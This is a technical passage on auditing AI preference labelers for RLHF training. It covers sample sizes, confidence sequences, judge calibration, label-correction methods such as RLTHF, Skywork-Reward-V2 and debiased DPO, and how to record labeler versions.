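The developer needs some other signal that predicts which labels people will accept. Possible signals include the labeler's confidence, whether it still prefers the same response when their order is swapped, and whether a second labeler makes the same choice. *AURA* (2026) estimates the probability that the AI's choice matches a person's for each unreviewed preference pair, and uses new human labels to improve the estimates.

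These signals are weaker than they look. With an R² of 0.1, the number of labels needed for a margin of 5 points falls only from 246 to about 221. The table applies the formula to several signals in the invented batch. The calculation for the second labeler assumes that the human labels are correct.

| Signal | R² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 246 |
| Low or high confidence, as in the example above | 0.06 | about 231 |
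| Whether the choice reverses when the order changes | 0.12 | about 216 |
| Second labeler, also right on 78% of pairs, with correlated errors (0.391) | 0.12 | about 216 |
| Same, with independent errors | 0.24 | about 187 |
| Second labeler right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors | 0.55 | about 111 |

The difference between the confidence groups' agreement rates, 60 and 84 percent, is less useful than it sounds, because most low-confidence labels are right and many high-confidence ones are wrong. The correlation of 0.391 is the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured between AI judges, so the fourth row is probably more realistic than the fifth. Only a clearly better second labeler saves a large share of the human work, and a developer who has one should consider using it to label the batch.

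Running a second labeler on 5,000 pairs at just under a cent each costs almost $50. With an R² of 0.12, it saves about 28 human labels, or $28 at a dollar each, so for ordinary preference labels it would be cheaper to pay for the extra reviews. A signal this weak can still be worth using if the reviewers are physicians, whose labels cost more, or if the developer has already run the labeler in both orders and has the signal for free.

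### When calibrating a judge takes more labels than it saves

Another way to use human labels is to measure a judge's error rates and then correct its verdicts. Choi and colleagues tested this by having one AI model check another's answers. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share α of wrong ones. If it accepts a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

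For example, if a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers, 30 percent of wrong ones, and 78 percent of all answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 80 percent. People have to label enough answers to estimate the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. The closer those two rates are, the more an error in either one changes the result.

The researchers paired eight models in all 56 combinations of answering model and judge. Only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and none on MMMU-Pro, needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit with the same precision. Even these counts favor the judges, because they assume unlimited free AI verdicts and a ready supply of answers known to be right and wrong. When the researchers included the price of the AI verdicts, the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged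 from about 9 cents to $21.55, depending on the pair.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 percent of the time, but using it would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right so often that a judge could score over 80 percent by accepting every answer. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where 100 human labels were as useful as 145 without the judge.

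This result doesn't contradict Kim's, because the two methods use the AI differently. Kim's method bases its estimate on the human ratings and uses the AI to make that estimate more precise, while Choi and colleagues' judge-based method bases its estimate on the AI's verdicts and uses human labels to correct them. The same judge can do badly in one role and moderately well in the other. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 percent of correct answers and 40.2 percent of wrong ones, and was right 70.0 percent of the time. Based on these pooled figures, calibrating it would take about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. But its verdicts have an R² of about 0.20 with the answer key, so the doubly robust estimator would need about a fifth fewer labels than a direct audit.

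The questions in both benchmarks have known answers, and an answer key replaced the human reviewer. Preference labels have no such key, and reviewers often disagree. The counts of 6 and 0 out of 56 are therefore weak evidence about how often calibration would help with preference labels. If anything, noisier reference labels would make a judge's error rates harder to estimate.

### Minimum numbers and separate tuning data

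Corrections based on a handful of human labels are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, such as a policy. The paper's software package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections to AI scores and does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels. Thirty labels are enough for the statistical methods to behave properly, but the results are still imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 points when the agreement rate is 80 percent.

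Arawjo also recommends checking whether the AI is worth including. The squared correlation between AI and human scores should be at least 0.4. At that level, combining the human labels with the AI scores is about as informative as having one and a half times as many human labels. Below 0.2, a researcher should improve the AI judge or use only the human labels. By that standard, most of the signals in the table above are too weak to justify collecting them just for an audit.

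The human labels used to tune the labeler must be separate from those used to correct its scores. Suppose a developer reads 246 reviewed labels, rewrites the labeler's prompt to fix the disagreements, and then measures agreement on the same 246. The new rate will look too high because the developer wrote the prompt to suit those labels. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as adjusting the wording after glancing at a few disagreements. The same rule applies to any model that predicts which labels are right, so the developer should fit it on one set of human labels and apply it to another.

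The correction can still be necessary when AI judges agree well with human raters. Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average scores from trained raters didn't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI judges also scored the essays, and their average had a kappa of 0.66 with the raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic, a level that researchers often call substantial agreement. But a test on the raw AI scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one of them. After the correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

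In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most frequent when agreement was high, at 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures. This is probably because a small bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the judge has little random error. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced false findings but didn't eliminate them.

### Stopping the review early

An ordinary 95 percent interval doesn't account for a developer checking the results as human labels arrive and stopping once they seem clear. It has a 5 percent chance of missing the true rate at one sample size, chosen in advance. Each further look adds another chance of missing it. If the developer calculates an interval after every 100 labels up to 1,000, the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true rate is about 19 percent.

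The damage depends on the stopping rule. If the developer stops as soon as an interval lies entirely above a 75 percent threshold, a labeler whose true agreement rate is exactly 75 percent will pass about 10 percent of the time, instead of 2.5 percent with a single check, because the review continues after low results and stops at the first high enough one. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is less harmful, since the width of an interval for an agreement rate depends mostly on the number of labels. But an early run of matches can still make the interval misleadingly narrow and end the review too soon.

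*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence for reviews that may stop at any time. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true rate. The developer can check the interval after every label and stop for any reason, and the interval will still be valid.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted 5 percent among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the nth look an error probability of

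δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

where δ is 0.05 and π is the number 3.14…, not an audit probability. These shares become smaller and smaller, and even an infinite number of them add up to exactly δ. With one look per label, the interval after n labels is the observed rate plus or minus

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

This formula is simple, but it needs about 4,170 labels to reach a margin of 5 points. If the developer looks at the results only after every 100 labels and divides the 5 percent among those looks, 2,100 labels are enough.

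Gao and colleagues developed a more efficient confidence sequence that also uses AI judgments and targeted reviews. They tested it by estimating how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as the labeler, agreed with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two models. The true agreement rate in the 10,000 comparisons was about 62 percent. The method used extra information about each pair from three cheaper AI judges and set audit probabilities as it went along.

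Their method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 0.10 wide. The best competing method, adapted from *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, needed about 1,100. In separate simulations, the intervals remained valid when the AI judges were strongly biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when all of them failed on the same 8 percent of items. The random audits guarantee validity, and the quality of the judges affects only how many human labels the method needs.

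An interval 0.10 wide has a margin of 5 points, and both methods used a 95 percent confidence level, so their results are directly comparable with the earlier sample sizes. A single planned look needs at most 385 labels, whatever the agreement rate, and uses no AI judges at all:

| Plan for a margin of 5 points, agreement rate near 62% | Human labels |
|---|---|
| One planned look | about 362 |
| One planned look, with no prior estimate | 385 |
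| Up to ten planned looks, one every 100 labels | 800 |
| Gao and colleagues' confidence sequence | about 870 on average |
| Best rival confidence sequence | about 1,100 on average |
| Simple confidence sequence, one look every 100 labels | 2,100 |

The plan with ten looks uses a 99.5 percent interval each time, so the chance that any of the ten intervals misses the true value is at most 5 percent. It needs about 743 labels, so it would stop at the eighth look, after 800 labels. That is fewer than either of the more sophisticated methods needs, but the developer has to fix the schedule in advance.

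Being able to stop at any time therefore requires more than twice as many labels as checking the results once, at a planned point. Gao and colleagues' simulated data give a similar figure. After 10,000 items, with people reviewing about a fifth of them, their confidence sequence was 0.054 wide, while an interval calculated once at the end was 0.034 wide. Narrowing the confidence sequence to 0.034 would take about two and a half times as many labels.

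If the developer only wants to know the agreement rate to within 5 points, one planned look is clearly better. Early stopping is more useful for making a decision, particularly when the labeler may be very bad. Suppose the developer plans to review 440 labels to decide whether agreement exceeds 75 percent, and only 55 of the first 100 match. Even the simple confidence sequence, with a look every 100 labels, already puts the true rate below 70 percent, so the developer can reject the labeler and skip the other 340 reviews.

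People should review the sample in random order so that early results are likely to resemble later ones. If they start with all the coding questions, the first 100 labels measure only the labeler's performance on code. A confidence sequence accounts for checking the results repeatedly, but it doesn't correct the bias from reviewing labels in a non-random order.

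## Correcting the labels or the training after a review

A finished audit gives the developer an agreement rate and a set of disagreements between people and the labeler. The batch passes if the rate meets the threshold the developer set beforehand. If it fails, the developer can use the disagreements to find out what to repair. A badly worded rule needs to be rewritten, and collecting more human labels won't fix it. If the labeler can't open the documents it has to judge, the developer needs to give it access, because rewording the rule won't help.

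| What the review finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Agreement above the threshold, no severe errors, no pattern in the disagreements | Accept the batch |
| Disagreements that trace back to a vague, missing or misread criterion | Revise the rubric and relabel |
| Labels near chance in one stratum that training can do without | Exclude the stratum |
| Many errors in a small group of pairs that people judge better than the labeler | Send the group to people |
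| A bias throughout the batch that survives a new rubric | Correct the training loss |

### Matching the repair to the errors

The disagreements are worth examining even when a batch passes, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose people reviewed 246 labels and disagreed with 54. If length had nothing to do with the errors, the labeler would have chosen the longer response in about 27 of the 54, give or take 4. If it chose the longer response in 36, it probably has a length bias, and a reward model trained on the batch would learn that bias.

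Before revising the rubric to remove a pattern, the developer should check whether people share it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs in which one response used markdown formatting and the other plain prose. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and favored markdown 57 percent of the time. Four of the judges favored it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than that, but GPT-4o favored it about as often as the people did. An instruction to ignore formatting might improve those four judges and make GPT-4o worse. With so few pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is uncertain whether the judge with the 17-point gap favors markdown more than people do.

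Sometimes the labeler lacks information rather than instructions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges and people respond differently to citations in long answers, in ways that vary between datasets. Superficial features, such as a citation's year, swayed some judges. The paper suggests giving AI judges the same access to cited documents that people have, and writing specific rubrics for fields with established citation practices.

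Relabeling is cheap, at less than $2,000 for the whole invented batch. The developer should relabel every pair the revised rule could affect, not just those that people found to be wrong, or the file will contain labels made under two different rules. A revision can also make correct labels wrong, so both the new errors and the corrections are worth counting. If the new rubric resolves 15 of the 54 disagreements and creates 9 new ones, agreement rises by only 6 labels in 246. A bug in the code that reads the labeler's answers is easier to correct, because the developer can fix the code and rerun it on the stored answers.

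Excluding a stratum is reasonable if its labels are poor and they aren't needed to train the policy. The developer should define the stratum by something known before labeling, such as the prompt's topic. If the developer instead dropped every pair in which the labeler chose the longer response, the shorter response would win in every remaining pair. The reward model will still score responses on an excluded topic by extrapolating from other topics, so the developer should also remove those prompts from policy training or find another source of reward for them.

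### A fresh sample after each change

If a developer uses an audit sample to rewrite the prompt or choose which labels to exclude, the same sample can't fairly test those changes. Suppose a batch has 20 strata of equal size, each with a true agreement rate of 78 percent, and people review 50 labels in each. Some strata will look worse than others by chance. If the developer excludes the five that look worst, measured agreement on the rest will rise to about 80.4 percent, although the true rate is still 78 percent.

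After any repair to a batch of labels, the developer needs people to review a new random sample from it. The exception is when the developer drops a stratum that they had decided in advance to exclude if it failed its own test. The existing results for the other strata then remain valid. The old human labels are still useful as worked examples for the labeler or as training data.

Repeating the cycle of revision and audit raises the chance that a labeler passes by luck. If each audit has a 5 percent chance of passing a labeler whose true rate is only at the threshold, and the revisions don't improve it, the chance that it passes at least one of three audits is 14 percent. A developer who plans for up to three rounds can keep the overall chance at about 5 percent by limiting the chance in each audit to 1.7 percent.

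### When a person should replace the labeler

Sending difficult pairs to people seems safe, but it improves the labels only if people judge those pairs better than the labeler does. If h is again a person's accuracy, a is the labeler's, and their errors are independent, then

(labeler's agreement with a person) − (agreement between two people) = (2h − 1)(a − h)

If people do better than chance, the right side is positive when the labeler is more accurate than a person and negative when it is less accurate. The developer therefore does not need to know either accuracy, and should send a group of pairs to individual reviewers only if the labeler agrees with people less often than people agree with one another.

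In the invented batch, the labeler agrees with people on 60 percent of the 50,000 low-confidence pairs. If two people agree on 74.5 percent of those pairs, people are right 85 percent of the time and the labeler is right 64 percent of the time. Having people relabel them all would then raise the accuracy of the batch from 90 to 95 percent, at a cost of at least $50,000. But if the pairs are hard for everyone and two people agree on only 58 percent of them, people are right 70 percent of the time and the labeler 75 percent, so relabeling would make the batch less accurate.

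The same calculation suggests that people should not review the high-confidence pairs. The labeler agrees with people on 84 percent of those pairs. If people are right 85 percent of the time, the labeler is right almost 99 percent of the time, and a single reviewer would add more errors than they removed. This assumes that the labeler's errors are independent of people's errors, so the developer should first check some labels in each group against outside evidence.

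Research on dividing a budget between people and AI judges is still limited. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 17 AI judges to test 15 budgets, which combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI judgments. Its selection method, NAOD, produced better policies than a rival method at all 15 budgets, as measured against a model fitted to human preferences. NAOD's advantage shrank as the number of AI judgments grew. Budgets with the same ratio of human to AI judgments gave quite different gains, which is a reason to distrust fixed rules such as one human label for every ten AI labels.

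*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) also found that AI scores can help choose which comparisons people should judge. It used 3,355 human judgments of responses from six older models. But its goal was to estimate how often people prefer each model's responses, so it is only indirect evidence about training labels.

### RLTHF: finding suspect labels with a reward model

Besides the labeler's confidence, a conflict with the rest of the file can be a clue that a label is wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, looked for such conflicts in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), published in February 2025.

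GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini first labels every pair, using a description of the task and a list of criteria. The researchers deliberately did not tune this prompt. They then train a reward model on the AI labels and use it to score the same pairs. For each pair, they calculate

(score of the response the label favors) − (score of the other response)

and rank all the pairs by the result. A large positive gap means that the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the file as a whole. A gap near zero means that the reward model found little to go on, and a negative gap means that it favors the other response, despite having trained on the label.

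Plotted in order, the gaps fall steeply, level off, and then fall steeply again. The researchers call the first bend the elbow and the second the knee. Labels before the elbow are mostly right, and those after the knee are suspect. The pairs at the very end have gaps as strongly negative as the gaps before the elbow are positive, and the method flips their labels without human review. People start with the suspect labels just before those pairs, where their corrections should have the most effect.

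The corrected labels then help train a new reward model. Each human label counts four times, and most of the AI labels come from well above the knee. The method leaves out many doubtful labels at first and adds more of them back in later rounds, as the data becomes cleaner. The new reward model ranks the pairs again, which reveals more labels that may be wrong. The researchers ran this loop on a random quarter of the data, with people labeling 4 percent of that quarter in each round, or 1 percent of the full dataset. The final reward model then labeled the full dataset for DPO.

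They tested the method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts:

| | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, as a share of the dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after the correction rounds | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy from AI labels | 49.2% wins | 59.2% wins |
| Policy from AI labels and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% wins | 59.8% wins |
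| Policy from RLTHF | 58.1% wins | 62.3% wins |
| Policy from human labels for every pair | 55.7% wins | 60.2% wins |

The wins are against a model trained only on example answers, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On both tasks, RLTHF clearly beat using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. Its lead over using human labels for every pair is about two standard errors on each task, without accounting for differences between training runs. At the same shares, the invented batch would need 12,000 to 14,000 human labels.

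These experiments, however, involved no new human labeling. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and the researchers first changed many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25 percent of the dialogue labels and 20 percent of the summary labels. The changed labels produced better policies than the originals, which suggests that many of the flips were right. But the result is a standard that is unusually easy for a reward model to learn, and RLTHF relies on a reward model learning the standard. Preparing it also took every human label in the dataset. The experiments therefore show that 6 or 7 percent of the labels can be enough to recover a cleaned standard, but a developer with ordinary, noisy reviewers may need more.

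RLTHF could also miss a bias that affects the whole file. If a labeler always chooses the longer response, the reward model will learn to do the same, and its scores will match every label. The wrong labels will then have large positive gaps, which place them far from the suspect labels that people review. As a partial safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1 percent of the data, before the first round. In the invented batch, that could be 100 labels. If 20 percent are wrong, the check would find about 20 errors, and the developer should revise the prompt before starting the loop.

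### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels that guide AI labels

RLTHF uses people to correct individual labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a July 2025 project by Skywork AI, also used human labels as examples for AI labelers, so each human label could influence many AI labels. The project collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. It called human-verified labels "gold" and labels made by language models under human guidance "silver."

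The work began with eight rounds on just under a million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Its mistakes showed where it needed more data, so they searched the unchecked pairs for similar cases. If the reward model gave the correct response in a gold pair a probability p of winning, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

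8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The method added eight new pairs for each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, and three for each one that it got right with a probability of 0.7. Several language models then labeled the new pairs. The prompt for each pair included up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels, and the models' combined votes decided the silver label.

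The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and people took no part in it. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone and used it, along with the best reward model from the first stage, to decide which existing labels to keep. In a later check, people agreed with 86 percent of the labels the two models kept and 92 percent of those they reversed. Two older reward models used in the same way reached 71 and 60 percent.

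Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, possibly far fewer. The team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost between 10 and 70 cents.

To measure what human guidance added, the researchers repeated the eight rounds with a reward model and language models doing all the filtering. The table gives the resulting reward models' average benchmark scores. "Reversed labels added" means the training data also included rejected pairs with their labels switched.

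| | Start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| AI filtering alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| AI filtering alone, reversed labels added | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, reversed labels added | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance raised the final score by about 5 points, or 8.5 with the reversed labels. Adding the reversed labels raised the score by 4 points when people had guided the filtering and by almost nothing when they hadn't, presumably because AI filtering alone was worse at identifying wrong labels.

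The benefit of human labels also depended on how people produced them. In a separate test, the researchers started with a reward model that scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Adding a description of the task and specific labeling guidelines raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, in which people also used search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from people working with these tools.

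The comparison is also weaker evidence about the newest labelers, because the researchers report that they couldn't afford to run fully automatic labeling at scale with the latest reasoning models. A combined vote of all their AI judges averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 88.6 for their best reward model, but it beat the reward model on the two benchmarks that test objective correctness. Human guidance may matter more for judging which response people prefer than for labeling answers the AI can verify.

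### Why adding a few human labels leaves the bias in place

Both projects changed or removed AI labels instead of just adding human labels to the file. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, human labels had almost no effect until the method gave them more influence. They ran five rounds on the dialogue data with GPT-4o mini's labels, starting from an accuracy of 75.0 percent. Accuracy rose to 75.7 percent without any human labels, and to 75.8 percent when they added human labels without giving them extra weight or removing doubtful AI labels. The full method reached 87.7 percent.

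The reason is that training fits the average label. Take pairs in which a short response is competing with a padded one. Suppose people prefer the short response with probability p, the AI labels favor it with probability q, and a share s of the labels in the file are human. The reward model or policy then learns from labels that favor the short response with probability

sp + (1 − s)q = p + (1 − s)(q − p)

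The bias in the AI labels is q − p, and if a share s of the labels are human, a share 1 − s of that bias remains. If p is 0.7, q is 0.3 and 20 percent of the labels are human, the result is 0.38, so training still favors the padded response. Adding more AI labels makes s smaller and moves the result closer to 0.3, which makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

Giving the human labels extra weight reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In this example, each human label would have to count more than four times as much as an AI label just to make the short response the favorite. Reaching 0.7 would require giving the AI labels a weight of zero, and the developer would then get no benefit from them.

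### Deriving the corrected loss

Xia and colleagues use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it. Their main method, debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), starts from the ordinary DPO loss. Write ℓ(π; label) for the loss of policy π on one pair with a given label. The developer would like to minimize the average loss on human labels, but most pairs have only AI labels. The two averages are related by

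average ℓ(π; human) = average ℓ(π; AI) − average [ℓ(π; AI) − ℓ(π; human)]

This is true for any labeler, however biased, because the AI terms on the right cancel. The developer can estimate the first average on the right from the large set of N pairs with AI labels. The second requires both kinds of label, but it can come from a much smaller set of n pairs. The corrected loss is therefore

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π; AI) − (1/n) Σ [ℓ(π; AI) − ℓ(π; human)]

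where the first sum covers the AI-labeled pairs and the second covers the doubly labeled ones. It is the same idea as prediction-powered inference, applied to a training loss instead of a percentage. In the example of the padded responses, the AI labels favor the short response with probability 0.3, and the doubly labeled pairs show that this is 0.4 too low. Subtracting −0.4 gives 0.7, which is what people prefer.

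Let m be the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the policy toward response A and away from response B. The loss is −log σ(m) if the label favors A and −log σ(−m) if it favors B, and the first loss minus the second is −m. When the AI and the person agree on a pair, the correction is zero. When the AI chose A and the person chose B, the correction adds m/n to the loss, so training can lower the loss by moving the policy toward B.

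With m = 0.8, for example, the loss is 0.371 for the AI's choice of A and 1.171 for the person's choice of B. The difference is −0.8, so the pair adds 0.8/n to the corrected loss.

The ordinary DPO loss can't fall below zero, but the correction on a disagreement keeps falling as the policy moves toward the person's choice. A large model could therefore lower the loss indefinitely by memorizing a few hundred disagreements without learning the pattern behind them. Xia and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes a policy of limited complexity, and in their experiments they trained for only two or three passes through the data. A developer should keep a separate set of human labels and stop training when performance on it begins to fall.

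### When the two sets of responses differ

The subtraction works only if the labeler's errors on the doubly labeled pairs are typical of its errors on the batch. This is one reason researchers usually correct for bias with a random subset, a practice *Metric Match* (2026) notes. If people have reviewed a random sample of the batch, the developer can use the formula unchanged. If some pairs were more likely to be audited than others, the developer needs to weight each correction by the inverse of the pair's audit probability, as in an audit estimate.

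A developer may instead want to use human labels from an older dataset, after running the current labeler on the same pairs. An older model probably wrote those responses, and the labeler's bias may be different on them. Xia and colleagues multiply each pair's correction by

w = [π_batch(A | x) / π_old(A | x)] × [π_batch(B | x) / π_old(B | x)]

where π_batch is the model that wrote the responses in the batch and π_old is the one that wrote the older responses. If the batch's model is three times as likely as the old one to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Pairs that resemble the batch count for more, and pairs that the batch's model would rarely produce count for less.

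These weights can be unstable for long responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a pair has 400 tokens and each is 1 percent more likely under the batch's model, the weight is about 54. A few pairs can then dominate the correction. The theory also assumes that the ratios stay within limits. If the old model is no longer available, the developer has to estimate its probabilities, which adds more error. The weights adjust for differences in responses but not in prompts. Reviewing a few thousand pairs from the current batch avoids these problems.

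Debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO) is a related method for policies that write new responses during training, when there is no fixed set of labels to correct. An AI judge estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's, and DIPO subtracts the judge's weighted error on a set of human-labeled pairs. The weights change as the policy changes, and DIPO limits how large or small they can get.

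### How well the correction worked

In the main experiment on DDPO, a small language model learned to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. Xia and colleagues created the AI labels by flipping 40 percent of the true labels at random, then restored the true labels for 20 percent of the pairs. A sentiment classifier compared the trained policies with the starting model. The policy trained with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 83.92 percent of comparisons, the one trained with the corrected loss won 93.30 percent, and the one trained with DPO on all the true labels won 96.14 percent. The correction closed about three-quarters of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on true ones.

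They ran similar experiments on summaries and dialogue, where the wins are against reference responses and a language model did the judging. These results are for the setting with little randomness in the policy's responses:

| Task | Source of the true labels | Errors in the AI labels | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 40% flipped at random | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
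| Summaries | People | 40% flipped at random | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue | People | 40% flipped at random | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B's own errors | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

The movie-review experiment used GPT-4o-mini in place of people, so it shows only that the method can recover one model's preferences. More importantly, the experiment used random flips, while the method is meant to correct systematic errors. A developer who knew the flip rate could undo the effect of random flips without any doubly labeled pairs.

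The last row of the table is a better test because its errors come from a real, weaker labeler, which agreed with the larger model on only 62.43 percent of pairs. The correction closed about 60 percent of the gap in this test, or 53 percent when the policy's responses were more random. But both labelers belong to the same model family, and the larger one also judged the finished policies.

None of these experiments includes a policy trained only on the 20 percent of pairs with true labels. Such a policy might have done nearly as well, because labels with 40 percent random flips contain very little information. It takes at least 25 of them to establish a preference as reliably as one true label does, so the noisy 80 percent of pairs added no more information than true labels on another 3 percent would have. Much of the improvement over ordinary DPO may have come from giving the true labels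 more influence. A developer who tries the corrected loss should also train a policy on the human labels alone and have people compare the two, to see whether the AI labels added anything.

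## Recording labeler versions and testing a change

An agreement rate or a bias estimate describes only the labeler that produced the labels. If the developer changes the model or edits the rubric, earlier audits describe a labeler that is no longer in use. The developer therefore needs to know which labeler made each label and have an easy way to test whether a change made the labels better or worse.

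### What identifies a version

A labeler version consists of everything that can change a label:

- the exact model snapshot, which is one fixed release of the model
- the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions
- the text of the rubric or constitution
- any worked examples
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls randomness, and the amount of reasoning allowed
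- the scheme for ordering the two responses
- the code that turns the model's output into a label
- the serving setup, including the cloud platform, the client program and the version of the provider's programming interface (API)

Changing any of these creates a new version. The developer can save them all in one file and compute its hash, a short string that changes if any character in the file changes.

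Parts that look minor can matter a lot. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Removing one sentence that told the models not to inflate or deflate their scores raised the share of papers rated acceptable by 8 to 21 percentage points. Replacing the client program's own system prompt with a single line lowered the share from 82 to 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but changed none of Claude Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. A prompt edit that doesn't affect one model's ratings may therefore still affect another's.

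The file should contain the text of the prompt, not a link to it. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and told developers to move the text into their own code. After that date, a record that held only a stored prompt's identifier would no longer show what the developer asked the labeler to do. The API version matters because it can limit the available settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. A developer who had set the temperature to zero to make labels more repeatable could no longer do so after moving to that version, even with the same model.

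### A record for one label

The record below is for the wine-stain pair. The labeler version is a reference to the saved file, so the prompt and rubric don't have to be copied into 200,000 records.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and policy | Pair 48,113, policy checkpoint 12 | Find other labels on the same policy's responses |
| Date and time | November 18, 2026, 14:05 UTC | Match a shift in the labels to a change by the provider |
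| Labeler version | L7, with the file's hash | Rebuild the labeler and find every label it produced |
| Provider's request ID | One for each run | Ask the provider about a specific call |
| Raw output, A shown first | "1": 0.60, "2": 0.15 | Correct a parsing bug without running the model again |
| Raw output, B shown first | "1": 0.27, "2": 0.48 | Recalculate the reversal rate |
| Parser status | Read normally | Count the labels that the code had to guess |
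| AI label and confidence | A, 0.72 | See what the reward model learned from |
| Audit probability | 0.014 | Give the human review its correct weight |
| Human review | A, reviewer 17, guidelines version 3 | Recalculate agreement, or recheck one reviewer's work |
| Origin of the AI label | AI | Keep it out of the human reference |
| Origin of the review | Human | Use it to check the labeler |

The origin field has three values: human, AI and AI-assisted. AI-assisted covers labels that both contributed to, such as a choice by a reviewer who had already seen the AI's answer. A human review should add a second label and leave the first unchanged, even if the two agree. Otherwise AI labels can end up in the file as human ones, which would distort every later check. If nobody reviewed a label, the record should show that and still include the audit probability, because estimates that combine AI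 and human labels use both pieces of information.

Raw output and parser status are easy to leave out of a record, and they can't be recovered later. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of AI judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points. But when the code couldn't read a judge's first answer, it recorded a vote for A without saving the answer or noting the failure, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from these default votes.

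If the labeler reasons in writing, the raw output can also show why a new version judges differently. Guo removed the scores from reviews by two versions of Claude Opus and had each version score the other's criticisms. Substituting the newer version's criticisms lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 35 points on average, whichever version did the scoring. In a neutral rewrite of the reviews, the newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older one 12. A large part of the change therefore came from the newer version's criticisms, which could not be seen from the scores alone.

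### Names that move and snapshots that disappear

A pinned model name always refers to the same snapshot. The provider can move an alias to a new snapshot, so the model can change while the developer's code stays the same. Pinned names and aliases can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned even though it contains no date, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. Google switches names such as gemini-flash-latest to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. It says its stable names "usually don't change," a weaker promise than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect different behavior between snapshots and recommends pinned versions.

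In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84 to 51 percent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same API name, between which the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed.

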